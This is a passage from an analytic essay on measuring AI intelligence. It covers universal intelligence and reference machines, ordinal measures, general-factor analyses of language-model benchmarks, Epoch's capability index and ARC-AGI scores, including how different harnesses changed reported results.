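To construct ξ′, Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from π. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2. An agent that follows π observes nothing that distinguishes the two, so it never gets evidence against the punishment. Departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, while staying is worth more than ε. An optimal agent therefore copies π, however foolish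 π is. Leike and Hutter point out that there is even a mixture under which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

Leike and Hutter agree that such mixtures are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would exclude them. An obvious candidate is that the machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs. The rigged machine can pass this test. For ε = 0.001, it needs at most 10 extra bits to imitate the standard machine. A program for the reverse has to include a description of π, which is short if π does nothing. The test also assumes that someone has already chosen the standard machine. Leike and Hutter also discuss Markus Müller's attempt to judge how simple each universal machine is by how easily the others can imitate it. He looked for a stable set of probabilities and proved that none exists.

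They also prove, without using any weights, that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, some computable environment leads them to a point where their actions differ, then rewards whatever the supposedly inferior agent does there. So if "everything" includes every computable environment, the claim "B is better than A at everything" is false for any agents A and B.

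### A version that runs

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every possible input. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimate it by sampling. They generate random bits until these form a complete program, run the program as an environment, and record the agent's reward. The agent's average reward over the sample is its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). A given n-bit program is generated with probability 2^(−n), so shorter programs automatically get more weight.

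Their reference machine runs a version of BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that writes a random symbol. They discard programs that take more than 1,000 computing steps in any cycle. Rewards run from −100 to +100, and one random bit determines whether their sign is reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero.

Legg and Veness tested six agents, with 10,000 samples per test for all but the slowest. After episodes of 100,000 cycles, the order from lowest to highest was:

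1. Random, which acts at random;
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores what it observes;
3. Q(0), a standard method that learns how much each action is worth in each situation;
4. Q(λ), a more general form of Q(0);
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate;
6. MC-AIXI, which approximates AIXI by modelling its environment and planning ahead.

They expected this order. It held when they changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape and when they swapped the positions of the reward and the observation. They admit that BF was the only reference machine they tried, but they are somewhat encouraged that it was also the first. That is fair evidence against the worst fears about reference machines, since they did not have to search for one that gave sensible results.

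This is weak evidence that rankings on other machines would agree for agents with different strengths, because several of the six agents are refinements of one another. Q(0) is a special case of Q(λ), and Legg and Veness tuned each agent for its best result, so Q(λ) could hardly have scored much lower than Q(0) on any machine. MC-AIXI, the one agent that works very differently, lost its lead in shorter episodes, apparently because its complex model takes longer to learn. Whether it is more intelligent than HLQ(λ) depends on the length of the test, which the informal definition that Legg and Hutter started from doesn't mention.

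### The case for simplicity

Defenders of universal intelligence reply that weighting by simplicity is not arbitrary. They appeal mainly to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor well is part of being intelligent, and that a test should on average reward agents for doing it, as weighting environments by simplicity does. They add that computation is a fundamental idea that isn't specific to any culture or species, unlike the choice of puzzles in an IQ test.

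*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. Using Occam's razor is partly justified, because it gives a good reason to count environments with patterns more than environments without them, and that is enough to break the tie between Neighbour and Contrary. But Occam's razor is a rule about what to believe, while the weights in the formula determine how much each success counts. A haulage company wants its deliveries planned well however many bits it takes to describe its roads. If that description is 100 bits longer than that of a simple game, success at planning counts about 10^(−30) times as much in the formula as success at the game.

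Occam's razor also doesn't determine which reference machine to use. The machine determines which tasks count as simple, so choosing one is an indirect way of choosing tasks. Legg and Veness explain that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. They also consider a machine that resembles the real world, which would weight each challenge by how often an agent is likely to meet it. That version would probably be the most useful, but whoever built it would have to decide what the real world contains and how often each thing occurs.

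Once someone has made that choice and published it, the measure is testable. Anyone can check the claim that "MC-AIXI has a higher AIQ than HLQ(λ) on this BF machine over 100,000 cycles", and it could have turned out false. The claim that "MC-AIXI is more intelligent" can't be tested without specifying the machine and the length of the test.

### A measure on which no machine can design its better

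*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) proposes a different measure, based only on what an agent knows and not on rewards, and applies it to the question of whether machines could design more intelligent machines. The agent sits in an empty room forever and lists mathematical statements. It knows only true things, including everything that follows logically from what it knows.

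He measures such an agent with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω, followed by ω + 1 and, much later, ω × 2. In his notation, a program that prints nothing stands for 0, and a program that prints only programs for ordinals stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of those. A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on without end therefore stands for ω. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a program.

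Suppose that agent A knows that agent B is always right, and knows programs that list what B knows. Alexander proves that A must be more intelligent than B, provided that the agents know the basic rule for building ordinals. A has a program that lists every program B knows to stand for an ordinal. Since A knows that B is right about each of them, A knows that the listing program also stands for an ordinal, which is greater than all of B's.

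Alexander applies this to the idea of an intelligence explosion, which Hutter had discussed in an earlier paper. A machine that designs another presumably knows the new machine's code and, if it has designed it well, knows that it believes no mathematical falsehoods. By the theorem, the new machine is then less intelligent than its designer. Even someone who rejects the measure has to accept that there can be no infinite chain of such agents in which each knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful, because ordinals can't decrease forever. Alexander allows one exception, in which two machines could each write half of a third machine's code and keep it secret from the other, so that neither would know enough for the theorem to apply.

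He concludes cautiously that an intelligence explosion is "not a foregone conclusion". The theorem's assumptions justify that caution. It doesn't cover a designer that can't be certain its creation never makes a mathematical mistake. More importantly, the agents have unlimited time, so A gets credit for anything it could work out by running B's code. A programmer who loses to her own chess program could work through its calculations by hand if she had enough centuries. Most people would still say the program plays better chess than she does, but a measure with no time limit can't show that difference.

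Universal intelligence has no such restriction. An agent that only printed a stored copy of MC-AIXI's code would earn very little reward in most environments, yet it would have produced an agent with a much higher score. So a machine can produce a more intelligent one under this measure but not under the other, and neither result comes from an experiment.

Even the choice of number scale can determine the answer to a question about intelligence. Alexander asks whether a series of agents, each much more intelligent than the last, must eventually overtake any given rival. If each agent scores at least one point more than the last on an ordinary numerical scale, the series must overtake the rival. If scores are ordinals, the series may never overtake a rival that scores ω, because ω is larger than 1, 2, 3 and every other finite number. Legg and Hutter's scale stops at 1, so nothing on it can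 be 1,000 times as intelligent as an agent that scores more than 0.001. If people score higher than that, the superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than humans that Meta's chief AI officer warned about is impossible on this scale.

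## Do capabilities rise together closely enough for one score to represent them all?

One score could represent all of a system's capabilities, however the tasks were weighted, if systems that are good at one task were usually good at the others. People's abilities tend to correlate, and psychologists have argued for more than a century about what follows from that. Researchers have recently applied psychologists' statistical methods to language models, whose scores seem to correlate even more closely.

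### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed a single quantity, g, to explain this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes two meanings of g. One is a general factor, a statistical summary of the tendency of scores on different tests to rise and fall together. The other is a single ability that causes this tendency. The evidence for the general factor is very strong. Psychologists have found it in many populations, and when they extract it from independently built sets of tests, the results correlate above 0.95. They still disagree about whether a single ability causes scores to rise and fall together.

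Principal component analysis is a common way to extract a general factor. For language models, it starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

1. Rescale each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that hard and easy benchmarks count equally.
2. Work out the correlation between every pair of columns.
3. Find the weights that make the weighted sum of a model's scores vary as much as possible from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This weighted sum is the first principal component.
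4. Divide its variance by the number of benchmarks, which is the total variance after rescaling. The result is the share of variance that the first component explains.

Later components come from repeating the third step, while requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Factor analysis, a closely related method, first sets aside the variation specific to each benchmark. Researchers who use it often report shares of the remaining "common" variance, which aren't directly comparable with shares of total variance.

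If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is

r + (1 − r)/K.

If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.6, the first principal component explains 80% of the variance for two benchmarks, 68% for five and about 60% for a hundred. A high share is therefore weaker evidence for a single score when it comes from only a few benchmarks. For people, according to Krakauer, the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance.

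### What the benchmark tables show

Krakauer gathered published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half of the scores were missing, so his main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on each of five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component, a weighted combination of the five scores, explained 90% of the variance. Its weights were almost identical, so it is nearly the same as a model's unweighted average.

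Larger samples give somewhat lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the total variance. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, on 12 benchmarks and found a first component that explained 79.4% of the variance. Both studies took their scores from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be.

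The share drops further when the benchmarks are more varied. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran the analysis on a broad collection that included tests of operating a computer, understanding video and playing games. The first component explained only about half of the variance. This figure is rough because many scores were missing and Epoch had to estimate them from similar models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a strong correlation even between benchmarks from different categories, with a median of 0.68, compared with 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category.

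Krakauer writes that all 28 pairwise correlations across six benchmarks are positive, but six benchmarks have only 15 pairs. The 28 correlations come from a different set of eight benchmarks and range from 0.42 to 0.96. In the set of six, the correlation between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, is positive but only 0.04, so a model's score on one is practically useless for predicting its score on the other.

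Krakauer's title refers to a decline in the general factor. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven released over the following six months, and 64% among four released after that, when developers began to sell models that reason at length before answering. The 64% figure is very weak evidence of a decline, because four models with completely random scores on four benchmarks would give about 60% on average. With so few models, some benchmarks correlate by chance. He acknowledges that four models are too few for a significance test. The drop from 92% to 80% is more believable, though it is based on only 15 models.

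Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark data. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, and he concluded that models trade off one capability against another. But removing the component would produce most of this pattern anyway. Because the five weights are almost equal, removing it amounts to subtracting each model's average from its scores. The five remainders then add up to roughly zero, and five quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25 if their variances are equal. This doesn't explain which pairs stayed positive, however. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding, so there may be two smaller groups of capabilities beneath the general factor.

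### Date, size and shared training data

Psychologists usually test people of similar ages, but a table of language models mixes old systems with new ones built to beat them. This mix alone can produce a high correlation between benchmarks. Suppose that within each of two generations, scores on two benchmarks are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 5 points, but the newer generation averages 30 points higher on both. In a sample split equally between the generations, the two benchmarks correlate at 0.9. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations, since "models separated by years differ on almost any task".

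Researchers can adjust for this by working out how a benchmark's scores rise with release date and then analysing only how far each model scores above or below the trend. They can do the same with model size, usually measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for size in a sample of 4,395 models with scores on 19 multiple-choice tasks.

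| Study | Measure | Adjusted for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | First component's share of total variance | Release date | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | First factor's share of common variance | Release date | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Average correlation between tasks | Model size | 0.64 | 0.48 |

In all three studies, models that did better than expected on one benchmark still tended to do better than expected on the others. The size of the correction is uncertain. Zhu predicted a drop of at least 15 percentage points, observed a drop of 14.9 and reported that the prediction had failed. The 95% interval ran from a rise of about 5 points to a drop of about 33.

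Kearns makes a stronger claim, that the general factor in his data is illusory. In a standard factor analysis, he found one dominant factor with 72% of the common variance, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. When he included size explicitly in the analysis, three factors with 41%, 36% and 14% replaced the dominant one. But he had also changed the scale of the scores, stretching it near the top and bottom. When he changed the scale without including size, he got almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%, so including size can't be what made the dominant factor disappear. In Zhu's data, a similar change of scale had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. How dominant the factor looks seems to depend partly on how researchers choose to express the scores.

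These adjustments allow comparisons between models of the same age or size. A claim that machine intelligence has increased is about the trend itself, which is clear on the benchmarks in these tables. Scores improved broadly across them, and a single number summarises that improvement well, but it doesn't explain why the scores rose together.

One possible reason scores rise together is that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, so a larger and cleaner collection can raise scores in chemistry, law and history at once. Developers also know which benchmarks customers look at and work on all of them. Adjusting for date and size doesn't remove either effect. In their earlier study of 591 models, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance. They concluded that it reflected achievement, meaning what the models had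 learned, more than intelligence.

### Correlation without a general ability

In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that test scores would correlate even if there were no general ability, as long as the tests drew on overlapping sets of smaller abilities.

Suppose there are 100 independent elements, such as small skills or pieces of knowledge, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. A person's score is the sum of their strengths on those 60. Any two tests share 36 elements on average (60% of 60). If all elements vary equally, the correlation between two scores is the number of shared elements divided by the number in each test, which is 36/60, or 0.6. The first principal component of five such tests then explains 0.6 + 0.4/5, or 68%, of the variance. This is higher than the usual figure for people, even though the example includes no general ability, since someone who is strong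 on one element is no more likely than anyone else to be strong on another.

Larger overlaps produce higher figures. If each test draws on n of the 100 elements, the correlation is n/100, so tests that each drew on about 71 elements would match the 77% that Krakauer found after adjusting for date. Language benchmarks could plausibly overlap this much, since nearly all of them require a model to read English, follow instructions, recall facts and keep track of several steps.

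A defender of general intelligence could reasonably call a person's total strength across the 100 elements a general ability. But this total is another composite score, and it can grow only when particular elements grow. If the first five tests draw on an element that a sixth test doesn't need, improving that element raises the common factor without improving performance on the sixth test.

Thomson's model and a single underlying ability can produce identical correlations, so principal component analysis cannot distinguish between them. Krakauer mentions two more explanations from psychology for a general factor. In one, abilities start out separate and help each other develop. In the other, different tests draw on some of the same mental processes. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to intervene, for example by training a model on one kind of task and checking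 whether it improves on another that shares as little as possible with the first.

### How Epoch turns benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the most developed attempt to put general capability into one number. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, and at the end of 2025 there were 39 of them. The index gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, s. In its simplest form, the model's expected score on the benchmark is

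1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score climbs as ability rises. Epoch estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce all the scores it has. A benchmark is rated hard if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it.

This invented example uses two benchmarks. For simplicity, their difficulties and slopes are already known, and the fit minimises the squared errors.

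| | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 130 | 150 |
| Slope | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Expected score at ability 140 | 82% | 27% |
| Model P's score | 82% | 27% |
| Model Q's score | 60% | 52% |

An ability score of 140 fits Model P's results exactly. No single score fits Model Q, because its coding result alone would put it near 133 and its mathematics result alone near 151. The best compromise is about 140, so the two models get the same index, although P is 22 percentage points ahead in coding and Q is 25 ahead in mathematics. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results per model, which makes the index steadier, but a single number still hides uneven results, however many it combines. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and hacking.

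The method is very good at comparing models that never took the same test. A third model with a score of 50% on the mathematics benchmark would get 150, and we could rank it against a model tested only on coding. This is useful because a benchmark no longer separates the best systems once they all score close to the maximum, a state called saturation. The index can continue when new benchmarks replace saturated ones, as long as enough models have taken both.

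The scores have no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. It put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 in November 2025, with an interval from about 152 to 158, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

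These rates depend on the assumption that scores follow the S-shaped curve in the formula, which makes the step from 140 to 150 as large as the step from 130 to 140. If someone stretched the upper part of the scale and bent the curves to match, the new version would predict the same scores and rank the models in the same order, but recent progress would look faster. The index is therefore better evidence that models have improved than of how much the improvement has sped up.

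### What is left after the first component

Epoch's principal component analysis also yielded a second component, which was only just larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to benchmarks where a model carries out long tasks on a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

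Epoch compares two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many abilities that each have to be improved separately, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. The contingent world resembles Thomson's model, except that developers choose which elements to strengthen.

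Epoch considers the second component weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding and computer tasks did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. This reading is fair, though the component is small. Epoch adds that developers spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be strange if one ability governed everything. But they might do that even in a deep world, if specialised data were a good way to raise the underlying ability.

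Zhu examined more formally whether four of the study's 12 benchmarks measure something that the other eight don't, and used two kinds of test to do so. The four are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools.

In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Zhu used parallel analysis, a standard rule that keeps a factor only if its variance is greater than random data of the same shape would produce. After the adjustment for release date, the second factor had a variance of 0.91, below the 1.57 needed to keep it. By this test, there is one factor, and the economic benchmarks are more measurements of it.

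The predictive test measures how well scores on one hidden benchmark can be predicted from scores on the other 11. A model's average score on those 11 explained 77% of the variation in the hidden economic scores, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance, so by this test one number is not quite enough.

The tests give different results because they require different amounts of evidence. With 96 configurations, random data can easily produce a second factor with a variance of 1.5, so a real but small one doesn't stand out. It can still improve predictions slightly, and this becomes detectable over hundreds of predictions. The three factors also gave better predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by a slightly larger margin on average, so the difference between the tests doesn't show that economic work is a separate capability. The prediction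 result held for the linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed for methods that use decision trees.

Other researchers have found different numbers of factors in different data. Zhu mentions a study of 29 models that found three factors and a study of 60 models that found eight. Anyone who says that language models have one general capability should therefore name the benchmarks and the rule for counting factors they used.

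### Inside and outside the tested range

For models and benchmarks like the ones in these tables, a common factor can fill in a missing score, flag a result that looks too good given the model's other scores, or help a buyer estimate roughly how a new model will perform before anyone has tested it on everything. None of this requires a general ability. In Thomson's model with five tests, the average of any four correlates with the fifth at about 0.72, which explains about half of its variance.

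If a sixth test draws on none of the 100 elements, the first component of the first five still explains 68% of their variance, and their average still predicts each of them equally well, but that average is unrelated to the sixth. A high share shows that the tests in the table have something in common, but the only way to know whether another capability has it too is to test that capability.

Haznitrama and colleagues may have found such a case. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. The models' overall results had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. But for one of the tests, in which the model looks at a grid of shapes and picks the missing one, the correlation was only 0.09. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only a hint. It does fit the study's other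 findings. The models generally did much worse on picture puzzles than on the same kind of puzzle in text, and most standard benchmarks use only text.

The strong common factor in one set of tests can also differ from the one in another set. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *AGC-Bench*, scored 83 models on 67 sets of creative tasks, from jokes to scientific ideas, and averaged the results into six areas. One factor explained 81.5% of the variance across the six. The figure would probably be lower for the separate tasks, because averaging within each area removes some of the unevenness. They report that this creativity factor is related to general knowledge and reasoning but separable from both. If so, there are at least two general factors, and which one a researcher finds depends on which tests are included.

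GPT-6 Astra scores 17 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index. A haulage company that knows this has good reason to expect better results from Astra on coding and mathematics. It has some reason to hope for better delivery plans too, because planning may well draw on many of the same abilities. To find out, the company would have to give both models last month's orders and compare the routes.

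## Can the ability to learn be tested instead of particular skills?

If a machine could quickly learn almost anything, a list of what it can do today would matter much less. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. He argued that a high score on a known task may show only how much the system's developers put into that task.

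In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell wrote that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and researchers assumed that a machine would need these abilities to master it. People do use them when they play, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through possible moves, and researchers learned very little about human thought from its success.

According to Chollet, developers can make a program more skilled at a task without improving its ability to learn, either by building in their own knowledge of the task or by giving the program more training data. His extreme example of the second method is a program that stores a good action for each of a huge number of situations. In a new situation, it copies the action stored for the most similar one. With enough data it could master any video game, but it would be no better prepared for the next one. Chollet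 thought the learning systems of 2019 worked much like this program. OpenAI Five beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Yet it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

### The parts of the definition

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for three other things. The four parts are:

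- scope, the range of tasks the system is supposed to be able to learn;
- priors, what it knows before it starts;
- experience, the practice or data it gets on the tasks;
- generalisation difficulty, how far the final test differs from anything it has practised.

Suppose two programs end up planning deliveries in a new city equally well, but one needed 10 days of practice and the other 1,000. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by this definition, at least for tasks of this kind. The comparison would be unfair if the first program's developers had given it a map of the city. It would also mean little if the test repeated the practice orders, since a program could pass by looking up stored answers.

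Someone has to choose the scope of tasks on which the ability to learn is tested. Chollet cites the no free lunch theorem and rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness, which helps with swimming and mountaineering but would be useless on Venus. People are good at finding the shortest route through a set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. Chollet proposes limiting the scope to tasks that matter to humans, and he admits that preferring one scope to another is "entirely subjective".

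Someone also has to choose the priors. To compare machines with people, Chollet wants a test that requires only what humans know from birth. His list comes from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology, and covers objects and simple physics, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. The test should not use language or even arrows, and systems with more built-in knowledge than this should not take it. That rule is hard to apply to a language model, because its developers have trained it on an enormous amount of material and outsiders don't know how much of it resembled the test.

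Chollet's formal version requires a third choice, a reference machine like the one that caused problems for Legg and Hutter's formula. The tests he later built don't use that version.

One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that it is all we mean by the word in everyday use. The doubt is reasonable, because we also call people intelligent for what they can already do, however long they took to learn it. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could build a test on, and he doesn't claim that his is the one true definition.

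### Puzzles, then games

The first such test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus of 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. The same hidden rule, such as keeping only the largest shape, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorising answers should not help. The score is the share of tasks solved.

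ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, kept the format but used rules with more steps. Its designers also tried to exclude tasks a computer could solve by trying huge numbers of simple programs (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). People average about 30 seconds per task in the first version and 300 seconds in the second.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, replaced the puzzles with small games in March 2026 and described them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to find out by acting and watching what changes. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reactions don't help. The foundation keeps 110 of the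 135 games private.

To test human performance, the foundation invited 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level at the first attempt. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve all of them. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, but the two-in-ten rule doesn't guarantee that.

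The score compares the number of actions a machine takes with the number people took. The human baseline for a level, h, is the median among those who completed it. If the machine completes the level in a actions, its score for that level is

(h/a)².

A machine that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 1%. A machine that beats the baseline can earn a little extra, up to a limit. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Suppose a machine matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and never completes the fourth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25%. The overall score is the average across all the games.

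Two machines can therefore get the same score while winning different shares of the games. A machine that completed every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline would score 63%, and so would one that played perfectly in 63% of the games and completed no levels in the rest.

The foundation made the scoring more lenient soon after the launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was at first the second-best of the ten people, and beating it earned nothing extra. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led at that point with 0.37%. In the April version of the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, up from 0.25%, while OpenAI's GPT 5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. A more lenient rule can't lower a score by itself, so something else about the tests must have changed too. Every model scored below 1%, so their order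 meant very little.

### The scores so far

The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks by brute-force search. In 2024, a method that keeps training a system during the test reached 53.5%. The large developers' models improved quickly once they began to reason at length before answering. Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

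Smaller teams caught up within months. The best score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition was 24% in 2025. In December 2026 the foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25%. Her entry used open-source AI with no internet connection, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The table shows results from the foundation's standard setup and, where available, from one that uses the developer's own software to manage the model's memory.

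| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Developer's memory software |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

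### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses in which the foundation tested Astra on the same private games in September. The results differed by 37 percentage points. In the Standard harness, every developer's model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it saves. In the Provider Adapter, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and OpenAI's software shortened the conversation when it grew too long (compaction).

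Keeping the earlier reasoning mattered far more than increasing the reasoning effort. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, though it unexpectedly scored higher with effort set to none (35.2%) than at low effort. In the Provider Adapter, which kept the earlier reasoning, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six effort settings, and the runs cost less.

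ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the comparable one because every model plays under the same conditions, so a developer's memory software can't account for a difference between two models. That is a good reason to use it for comparing models. ARC Prize's belief that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions is less convincing, because the people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier and didn't have to rely on written notes. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, though outsiders can't see what the hidden reasoning contains.

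The dispute had begun in July with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction, compared with 7.8% on the official leaderboard. That is nearly five times as high, rather than the three times in the title, so the two figures may come from different sets of games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark, but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He concedes that different settings for different developers create "a potential parity issue", but thinks this is acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

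His distinction is sound, because a harness built for particular games can supply the skill. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, while in another it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, like the program in Chollet's paper that uses a table of stored actions. Strands Agents reports that its own general-purpose harness scored 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, against the model's official 30.16%, but this is a vendor's figure for its own product.

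Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter and 62.7% in the Standard harness. OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark, which is true only with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase in about two months.

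ARC Prize agrees that Astra reached human level on the benchmark's own measure. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected machines to need many more actions than people, even on games the machines could solve. The games tested that expectation, and it was wrong for the leading models.

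However, efficiency depends on what is counted. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a machine can reason for any length of time before each one. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted. Astra was therefore more efficient than people in moves but much less efficient in money. Chollet's definition also requires comparing how much earlier practice Astra and the testers had, which nobody outside OpenAI can do.

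ARC Prize did not call Astra a general intelligence, even with its 99.9% score. The foundation had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test a narrow part of that ability. Unlike most things people learn to do, they have fixed rules, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite end.

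### Buying a score on a learning test

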